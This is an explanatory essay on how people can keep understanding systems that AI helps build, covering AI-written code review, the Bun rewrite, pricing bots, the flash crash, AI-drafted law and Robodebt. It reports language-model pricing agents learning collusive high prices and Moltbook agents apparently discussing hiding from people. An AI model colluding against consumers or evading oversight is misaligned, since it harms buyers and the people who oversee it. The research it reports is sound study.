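In most software companies, a second programmer reads a change before it goes into the product. This catches mistakes and ensures that at least two people have seen the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers.

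The company reached its target after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The number of changes had tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. The share of changes reviewed by someone other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Roughly a third of changes therefore went in without a second person reading them, and if AI wrote the change, the person who submitted it may not have read it closely either.

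The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. They also didn't test how well anyone understood the code. A team can stop understanding a program while it keeps working, and find out only when it fails in a new way.

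The people who know a project best may also have less time to work on it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) compares software projects before and after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Afterwards, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code but wrote 19% less. Most of the additional code came from less experienced contributors and needed more rework to meet the projects' standards.

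### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision, with about 64 copies of the model working at once at the peak. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

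Anthropic put the new version into its programming tool Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it by inspecting an installed copy.

The rewrite added just over a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, a person would have to read 64 lines a minute without sleeping. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original but mostly checked the process that produced it. One copy of Claude wrote each piece, and two others, told to look for faults, reviewed it. The finished program then had to pass all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks.

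Sumner argues that the team can still maintain Bun because Claude translated it file by file and kept the old structure, so anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust. This is mostly convincing, but the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also performed a necessary step. Zig always runs such a line, but the Rust version leaves it out of the finished product, so the step was skipped and a feature for web developers sometimes broke. A programmer who relied on knowing the old code could easily have missed this.

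Bun was also a favourable case, because engineers already knew what the program should do and had an older version to compare it with. Reviewers have neither of these advantages when AI writes a new program.

### Can AI explain the code later?

Much old human code is badly documented, and its authors have often left. AI-written code might be an improvement, since a model can do the tedious work of writing comments and tests and can explain any part of the program on request. It can do the same for old human code, which could reduce teams' existing comprehension debt. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), most users of coding assistants reported productivity gains, mainly in writing and understanding code, although some found debugging harder. In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers took over code that others had written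 with AI. The experiment found no sign that this code was harder to maintain.

Oertel's results also partly support this optimism. Programmers in large companies spend much of their time on code that colleagues wrote, and participants understood code they had produced with a model better than code they had never seen. But a team can ask the author about code that a person wrote, while the person who knows a piece of AI-written code best may only have requested it and may understand it less well than an author would.

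Good tests make it safer to change code that nobody fully understands, as they did for Bun. But tests are a form of verification, and they cover only the situations somebody thought to test. Bun's tests existed before Claude translated the program. If a model writes both a program and its tests, both may reflect the same misreading of the request, and the tests will pass despite the error.

It is less clear how much comments and explanations help. In Balepur's experiment, students whose code had a higher proportion of comments tended to understand it less. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as students who only pasted in the instructions. Six students are too few to show that explanations are useless, and they may have asked because they were already lost. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes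 one file at a time did best, at 78%, though they also knew slightly more to begin with. Balepur and colleagues treat all these comparisons as exploratory.

An explanation of code is easier to check than an explanation of a neural network's decision. If the explanation is that a function rejects orders above a certain amount, a programmer can read the function or run it with a larger order. But someone has to take the time to check, and has to know which function to ask about. The model may also be unable to explain why the limit exists. If a manager chose it after a fraud three years ago and nobody recorded the reason, the code contains only the number.

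## Why is a system of interacting programs harder to understand than its parts?

Someone who has read every line of a program may still not know what it will do once it starts reacting to someone else's program. In April 2011, for example, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs, each following one simple rule, reacted to each other and pushed the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93.

The biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Used copies started at $35.54, but the only two new ones cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). Eisen checked the page every day and found a pattern, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook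 reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. When bordeebook's price was $2,198,177.95, profnath set its own at about $2,194,441, and bordeebook then raised its price to $2,788,233. After another round, bordeebook's price was about $3,536,675, which Eisen saw at the end of the second day. It reached its peak eight rounds later. Starting from $135, the climb to that peak would take 51 rounds, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

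Each rule is easy to understand on its own. Against a human seller who always charged $50, profnath would have charged $49.92 and bordeebook $63.53, and both would have stayed there. Against each other, their prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers is greater than one. If bordeebook had added 0.1% instead of 27%, both prices would have drifted down. But each owner presumably knew only one of the multipliers, and neither had set an upper limit. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed. Four days later profnath's price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*), so the owners had apparently left the rules alone.

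Eisen could work out bordeebook's pricing rule but could only guess at the reason for it. Perhaps bordeebook didn't have the book, and the extra 27% would have covered the expense of buying profnath's copy if a customer ordered one.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the report by the US share and futures regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

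Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company left the sale to a program whose only target was to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

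High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They rarely hold many contracts for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had built up. When too few other buyers appeared, they traded with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

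The selling program counted all of this as volume. If the same 1,000 contracts change hands ten times, the volume is 10,000, and a 9% rule allows 900 more sales even though nobody new wants to buy. The program therefore sold faster while real demand was disappearing. By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. At that point the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

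The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had shut themselves off because prices had moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether the data were wrong or a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms stopped trading altogether. For some shares, the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody had expected to trade at, so some sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

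The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using several programs that took price and time into account, along with some manual trading. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

### Six years of suspects

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange disputed the report, replying that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and less than 9% of trading while it was under way (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010). The second figure is a weak defence, since the program's target was 9%. Even a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

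In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his fake orders made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, a minute before the steep fall began.

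Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash (*The Flash Crash*, 2016). They examined the E-mini order data millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relationship with the price changes that followed. They think the big sale and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash. But they can't rule Sarao out, because some programs might have been monitoring for such orders, and the researchers had no access to the programs' rules.

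High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In a study also titled *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used CFTC records that identified all of the more than 15,000 accounts. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders responded to price changes on 6 May much as they had on the previous three days. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, whereas long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The crash therefore didn't require these traders' programs to malfunction or even to do anything unusual.

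Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen blame the flash crash on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets. They consider the mutual fund company a victim of the breakdown and estimate that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. Their explanation isn't conclusive either. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes, "We still don't understand the true cause".

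Perrow expected this kind of system to have accidents, and Nautilus compared modern markets to a nuclear power plant. At Three Mile Island, though, investigators eventually agreed on the sequence of causes.

### Too fast to watch

Most sudden price moves end long before anyone could intervene. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) that markets behave differently at speeds too fast for people to respond. For an earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, with at least ten steps in the same direction. They found 18,520, some lasting only 25 milliseconds, whereas a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to notice a checkmate.

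Johnson and colleagues explain these events by crowding. Each trader in their model looks at the last *m* price moves, up or down, which allows 2^(*m* + 1) different strategies. Very fast programs have time to consider only a few moves. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 100 programs will average about six to a strategy, and those six will trade at the same instant. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and programs seldom share one. Quadrupling the number of programs makes price swings four times as large in a crowded market but only about twice as large in an uncrowded one.

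A shortage of orders may be a simpler explanation for these price moves. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 such moves in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014, and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 moves happened on 28 January, almost all in American Airlines shares, as traders who had bet against certain companies rushed to buy back those companies' shares. Across both years, the biggest jumps tended to come with little trading, when few orders were available. Either a person or a program can cause such a shortage by cancelling orders, so Henrichs and colleagues doubt that it matters who did it. Johnson and colleagues had already said that telling the explanations apart might take data on who made each trade.

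### High prices without an agreement

Competitors who agree to keep prices high usually break the law. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement, and without communicating except through the prices they set.

Programs that interact can develop behavior that nobody wrote into any of them, as Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations published in 2020. Two firms selling similar products each let a program set their prices using *Q-learning*. Such a program tries out prices, keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit each one leads to, and gradually settles on the one with the highest estimate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the firms' profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for several rounds, and then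 both prices went back up. This response made undercutting unprofitable, although neither program had been written to punish the other.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same thing at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they identified likely adopters by sudden changes in pricing behavior, such as faster reactions to rivals. In a 2020 version of the study, adopting the software raised profit margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with just two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted it but rose by 28% if both did. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other, but the researchers had to infer it from prices, without seeing the software.

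Language models don't need long training to do this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told each of two models in plain language to maximise a firm's long-term profit. The models saw past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was also a machine. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. A few lines of the instructions made a large difference. Profits came close to those of a monopoly when the instructions repeated the point about long-term profit. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned selling more by charging less. A 2026 revision reports that the main results also hold with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

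Fish and colleagues also tested why the models set the prices they did. They rewound a simulation, replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The model then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. A company would find no mention of price wars or retaliation by competitors in its own instructions to such a model.

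A regulator also cannot predict prices by studying one seller's program. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of markets in which the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer, so prices should fall almost to cost. The researchers first tried every pairing of seven standard learning programs. One of these, UCB, is a published method that favours options which might still turn out well. It ended up charging close to cost against most of the other programs, but when it faced a copy of itself, the same rule kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed.

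Bichler and colleagues then connected language models to the market in different ways. Models that set a price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Models that read summaries and set a range of prices every 25 rounds moved toward competitive prices. When the researchers mixed setups, one model sometimes held its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first would occasionally cut its price briefly to win some sales, then raise it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep theirs above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a company has connected its model to the market, as well as the model and its instructions.

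### Hundreds of agents, or a million

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which 100 AI agents shopped for customers and 300 others represented businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A business that tested only its own agent might never notice this. The researchers could see it because they had every agent's messages and knew which offers were better.

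Investigators had much less evidence about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and soon reported having 1.5 million of them. Agents appeared to be founding a religion and discussing how to hide from people. The security firm Wiz then found that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet. The database showed that about 17,000 people owned all the agents. Wiz also found that the site could not check whether a post came from an AI model or from a person pretending to be one, so nobody could reliably tell how much of the public conversation was the agents' own behaviour.

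### What a full record leaves out

Regulators' record of the flash crash covered 19 billion traded shares and the best prices on offer for more than 7,800 securities on every exchange in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). Nearly two weeks after the crash, regulators had six working hypotheses.

Records like these show what happened and in what order, as long as they are complete. Kirilenko and colleagues could see which account made each trade, but their data left out orders that never led to a trade, such as most of Sarao's. Aldrich and colleagues had the orders but not the traders' identities, which the exchange doesn't make public. Even combined, the two datasets would not show what would have happened if the mutual fund company had sold more slowly. That depends on how thousands of programs and people would have reacted, and a log contains only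 their reactions to what actually happened.

Simulation can help because researchers can change one thing and run the market again. Aldrich and colleagues built a model in which a large sale causes a crash without any bad news, but they say other explanations are possible. Fish and colleagues could draw a firmer conclusion because they reran the actual agents. Bichler and colleagues wrote a short program that imitates how one of their language-model setups chooses prices. The program mostly sticks with recent prices that made money and occasionally tries a slightly higher one. People can reason about a rule like that, though it may not describe the same model in a different setup.

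*Circuit breakers*, which pause trading when prices move too far, work without anyone understanding why prices moved. After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a five-minute pause for many shares, triggered when a share's price moved 10% within five minutes. A pause gives people time to check their data, but this rule wouldn't respond to a 0.8% jump that lasts 25 milliseconds. Pauses can also interact. During the crash on 6 May, the exchange's five-second stop seemed to help, while the firms' own automatic pauses removed buyers of shares just when they were needed. The benefit of the five-second stop is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that some trade reports had been arriving late since the start of the crash, and that prices recovered soon after the data feed began labelling them as late.

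An *agent identifier* would link every order or message to a program and an owner. Kirilenko and colleagues needed CFTC records that already identified accounts to find that the high-frequency traders had not behaved unusually. On Moltbook, reliable identifiers might have distinguished the agents from the impostors. Identifiers would help much less with high prices. Bichler and colleagues knew which program set every price, but still had to run the market to find out where prices would go.

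## Can people know the law when machines write and apply it?

People can't opt out of the law, whereas a shopper can ignore a book about flies priced at $23 million. They need to be able to find out what the law requires so they can plan around it and object when officials break it.

### King Rex

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made this point in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about King Rex, a well-meaning reformer who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex starts by deciding each dispute as it comes, and nobody can find a pattern in the decisions. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. Next he offers to judge each year's disputes by rules he will announce afterwards. When he finally publishes a code, even lawyers can't understand it. Experts clarify the wording, which exposes contradictions. A later version demands things people can't do, and Rex then amends the code so often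 that nobody can keep up. In the end the code is clear and stable, but Rex's judgments bear no relation to it.

*Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) describes that last failure as a lack of "congruence" between announced rules and their enforcement. Fuller thought a ruler who failed badly enough at any of the eight requirements had not made law at all. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that a wicked ruler could meet all eight, which only make law effective. But even on Hart's view, people can't follow rules they have no way to discover.

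Fuller argued that publishing laws is worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred reads them, because other people copy those who know the rules. Publication also lets the public criticise a law and catch officials who ignore it, so a few readers can protect many people who don't read the law.

### How little people read before AI

Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020) found in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* that between 1994 and 2018, federal statutes grew from 14.0 million words to 21.2 million in the United States and from 4.5 million to 7.4 million in Germany. Most of the growth came from the welfare state and the taxes that pay for it. The number of cross-references rose by 53% in the United States and 81% in Germany, so a reader more often has to piece a rule together from several places.

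US regulations, which agencies write under powers granted by Congress, are longer and have grown faster. They went from 43.9 million words in 1998 to 84.3 million in 2019, according to *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021). Someone reading full time at 250 words a minute would need more than two and a half years to read them all, and agencies would have changed many of them by then. Nobody needs to read them all, though. Coupette and colleagues also note that references increasingly point to a few prominent sections, so the law has become harder to navigate, but not as quickly as its word count has grown.

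People read contracts even less. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to software companies' websites. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes a company, PC Pitstop, that hid an offer of a $1,000 reward in its licence and waited four months before anyone claimed it.

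Some economists argue that a few careful readers are enough here too. If a seller can't tell who reads the terms, it has to offer everyone terms that the readers will accept, or lose their business. In one well-known illustration of this "informed minority" argument, about a third of buyers are informed. Bakos and colleagues estimated that a software company would be better off losing every buyer who read the licence than adding one useful term, a promise of maintenance and support. The readers they observed were too few to restrain a seller, though concern for its reputation still might.

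### Laws drafted by machine

On 14 April 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) quotes the ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as promising a "faster and more precise" process. The government hoped to cut the time needed to issue legislation by up to 70%, for example from ten months to three.

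A month later, its Cabinet secretariat gave a reason in *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025): regulations had multiplied, and some were redundant or overlapped, so legislators struggled to keep them up to date. The planned system would map all the country's legislation, simulate a rule's effects before it came into force, and enforce rules automatically through government databases. Human legislators would still approve every rule.

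The system isn't finished. In November 2026 the minister in charge, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government aimed to offer it to federal and local bodies the following year, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). It would find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review, then measure the effects of legislation in real time. In September the Cabinet had approved 32 AI assistants to analyse policies and legislation, as Al Amir (2026) reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. It is too early to tell whether any of this will make Emirati law easier to know. Real-time measurement could help legislators correct mistakes quickly, but if they amend laws every time the measurements change, they will repeat one of Rex's failures.

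Faster drafting may not produce much more law, because people still have to agree on what it should contain. *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, treats complexity as the bigger concern. A model can write separate provisions for thousands of special cases, and somebody could use those provisions to hide loopholes that go unnoticed until they take effect. The essay also describes an ordinance on water meters that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed unanimously in 2023 without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

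The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's general counsel had told staff that a draft should take Gemini no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said. At a demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the rule. The department expects its staff to correct such errors, but it has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

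The presenter at that demonstration dismissed most of the text in regulations' preambles as "word salad". But a preamble gives the agency's reasons, which judges examine when somebody challenges the rule. If officials settle on a policy and a model then supplies the reasons, the preamble is a post-hoc explanation and may contain good arguments that played no part in the decision. Human drafters have surely written such explanations too, but they at least had to find out what the officials were thinking.

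People who challenge a rule may never learn that AI helped draft it. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, notes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog that agencies don't say which rules they drafted with AI, and readers can't reliably tell from the text. Challengers may not always have a record to request either, because agencies need to preserve only some AI-related material, according to Graham's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Courts can't object to AI drafting that nobody knows about, even though former officials quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI.

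### Contracts that only machines read

When lawyers wrote contracts themselves, each extra clause took one side time to write and the other side time to read. AI makes both much faster. Suppose a supplier's model adds a clause about floods. The customer's model drafts an exception, and the supplier's model then narrows it. Each change is sensible and takes seconds, so a 60-page contract might grow to 200 pages. The two managers sign it after reading one-page summaries, and if the summaries differ, they may believe they have agreed to different things. Compliance reports could grow in the same way if a bank's model writes them and the regulator's model summarizes them.

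There is little evidence yet that this is happening. A study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor found that software licences were already getting longer and more favourable to sellers between 2003 and 2010, well before language models, and became no easier to read. Nobody appears to have measured whether contracts have grown further since companies began drafting them with AI. Governments, however, are preparing for more machine reading. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that US agencies are building AI tools to sort public comments, some presumably written by AI, on proposed rules.

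AI might create the informed minority that Bakos and colleagues couldn't find. They concluded that shoppers are put off by the effort of reading and understanding the terms, and an AI assistant could do both for every purchase. If enough buyers used one, sellers with bad terms would lose business. But this works only if sellers can't tell which buyers read the terms. A seller whose software recognised AI assistants could offer better terms to the buyers using them and worse terms to everyone else.

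### A speed limit for one driver

Lawmakers have traditionally had to choose between rules and standards. A rule such as "Do not exceed 60 miles per hour" is clear but takes no account of fog. A standard such as "Drive at a reasonable speed" fits every situation, but a driver may learn what it required only from a judge after an accident. The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology will make this choice unnecessary. In their account, lawmakers will set a goal, and machines will turn it into a *microdirective*, a simple command for one person in one situation.

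Suppose lawmakers want to minimise the combined cost of accidents and travel time. At speed *v*, a mile of driving costs *a*/*v* in time, where *a* is the value of an hour, and *kv*² in expected harm, where *k* measures the danger. The total is lowest when *v* is the cube root of *a*/(2*k*). If that speed is 60 miles per hour on a dry afternoon and rain doubles the danger, the limit shown on the dashboard drops to 48. For a new driver who doubles the danger again, it drops to 38.

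Such a limit would be clearer than "reasonable speed" and would never require more caution from a driver than was needed to meet the goal. Lawmakers would also have to say explicitly how much an hour is worth compared with a life. Voters could argue about that number more easily than about a thousand pages of traffic regulations.

Fuller's other requirements are harder to meet. Drivers learn the limit only when they reach that stretch of road, so the government has published a command but not a rule that anyone could study beforehand. Frequent changes may not matter much for speed limits, since drivers adjust to the road anyway, but they would matter for tax rules, because people plan their pensions decades ahead. The law also must not demand the impossible, so if the limit drops from 60 to 48 just before a camera, the system has to allow drivers time to brake.

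If the same system set the limit and fined anyone who exceeded it, the public would have no separate rule to check the fine against, even though congruence would look perfect. A real system would probably estimate *k* with a model that used hundreds of facts about the road, the car and the driver. A driver told to do 38 while others passed at 48 couldn't tell whether the model had judged the risk correctly. The few people who, in Fuller's account, read the law carefully couldn't help either, since there would be no shared rule to read. Fuller's story ends with Rex's successor handing government to psychiatrists and public relations experts, so that people can be happy without rules.

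### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a much simpler program, which became known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received benefits. The law based their benefits on what they earned each fortnight, but Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records and in many cases divided it evenly across 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and lawfully claimed benefits until June. Averaging makes it look as though this person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, and so was overpaid. The department then asked the person to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old. It issued debts to people who couldn't.

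Many people didn't understand where the debt had come from, and the staff who answered their calls often couldn't explain it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in 2017 that some staff didn't know enough about how the system worked. People had to disprove a calculation that nobody had explained to them, instead of the department having to show that they owed money.

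Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, so campaigners and lawyers could work out what the department was doing and compare it with the published law. A neural network that estimated each person's fortnightly pay would have been harder to examine, as the judges in the Loomis case found with a secret risk score. The campaigners and lawyers might still have won, because the law required evidence of actual earnings, which even a more accurate estimate would not have provided.

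In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that courts can't hold autonomous AI to account because its operations fall outside the categories of legal and illegal. The Robodebt case suggests that this claim is too strong when a government uses the program. The court didn't have to decide whether the software had broken the law, because it was the government that had claimed the money.

### Asking a machine what the law is

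For most people, knowing the law has meant asking a lawyer, if they could afford one. A tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit can now ask an AI model and get an answer in a minute for almost nothing. AI is well suited to this because much of the difficulty that Katz and colleagues describe lies in collecting pieces of a rule from different places. The answer can be wrong. In 2024, journalists found New York City's official chatbot telling employers that they could take a share of workers' tips. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and the people who gain most from them are those who had no lawyer to ask.

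AI can also help with failures that Fuller blamed on lawmakers. It can search millions of words for contradictions, which no team of lawyers could do in a reasonable time. Ohio began using AI to revise its regulations in 2020, and Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, says this removed 2.2 million unnecessary words. Somebody still has to check that the deletions didn't remove legal protections. AI could also compare thousands of official decisions with the statute behind them, which might have exposed Robodebt much sooner.

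Still, people can get an answer about their own case without learning the law. A tenant who learns from the model that landlords must return deposits within 30 days, with the section cited, has learned a rule that neighbours can also use and that all of them can ask their representatives to change. A driver who learns that the limit is 38 doesn't learn what it is for anyone else, or what it will be on the same road tomorrow. To argue that the system treats new drivers unfairly, someone would need the limits it set for thousands of people and the facts it used.

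Al Hammadi's example was a trade licence that an AI agent processes and issues. She said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a mistaken or biased decision. Legal rights to an explanation also usually work one person at a time. This protects the applicant, but winning an objection doesn't necessarily correct the rule for anyone else.

Robodebt shows how large that difference can be. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging incomes couldn't prove a debt, and the people who had appealed won. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't appeal to the higher level, where it did publish them. Other recipients had no way of knowing about the rulings, and the department kept averaging incomes for more than two years.

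## How far can people follow superhuman reasoning, with AI teachers to help?

Anyone with a calculator can follow the sums behind Robodebt once somebody has explained them. But AI systems also produce plans and arguments that top experts struggle to follow, and whether a good teacher could help depends on what makes them hard. An argument may take too long to read, have more interacting parts than a person can keep in mind, or have no short explanation. It may also rest on a concept that a human mind could never form, in which case no teacher would help.

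### Reading time

The Riemann proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a day was about 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or almost 24 years at 2,000 hours a year. Twenty-four people could finish in one year, but each would know only a small part of the argument, and somebody would still have to work out how the parts fit together.

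At the same pace, though, the compact edition that Rubinstein checked, at 76,000 lines, would take 211 hours to read, or a little over five working weeks. The readable edition, meant for people, has 300,000 lines and would take about five months. It is four times as long as the compact one, presumably because readers of a denser text lose the time they saved when they work out what each line means.

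### Working memory

People can keep only about four separate items in mind at once, according to a widely cited 2001 review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how such a limit affects reasoning. They asked people who had experience in statistics to interpret graphs of how several factors interact, such as how much icing improves a cake depending on the cake's flavour and whether it is fresh. Participants coped with three interacting factors but found four much harder. With five, they did no better than guessing.

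Experts get around the limit by grouping items. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon let chess players look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. A master put back far more pieces than a beginner if the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage if the pieces were placed at random. The master had learned thousands of patterns and could remember several pieces as one item, rather than having a better memory in general.

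A neural network may combine thousands of quantities at once. Writing them all down would help a reader remember them, but understanding what they do together requires a concept that replaces many quantities with one, as "pressure" does for the collisions of gas molecules. A teacher who can supply such a concept makes the working memory limit matter much less.

### Truths with no short explanation

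Sometimes no such concept exists. Mathematicians measure the complexity of a string of digits by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record, because there are too few short programs to print every possible record. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program. A string is *incompressible* if no program shorter than the string can print it.

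If a system's behaviour depends on a mass of facts with no pattern, no teacher, however clever, can explain it briefly. Most useful systems probably depend partly on patterns and partly on such facts. A model that predicts which chemicals are poisonous might rely on a few principles and a very long list of exceptions. Chemists could learn the principles in an afternoon, but they would still get the exceptions wrong.

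Kurt Gödel announced a related result in 1936. Some theorems have only enormously long proofs in a given formal system, although a stronger system can prove them briefly. To see how this can happen, take a system *S* that proves nothing false, and construct this statement:

*G*: "*G* has no proof in *S* shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

If *G* were false, it would have a short proof in *S*, and *S* would have proved something false. So *G* is true, and its shortest proof in *S* has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a proof exists, because *S* can check every shorter string of symbols and confirm that none proves *G*. Yet the argument above shows that *G* is true in only a few lines, because it uses an assumption from outside *S*, that *S* proves nothing false.

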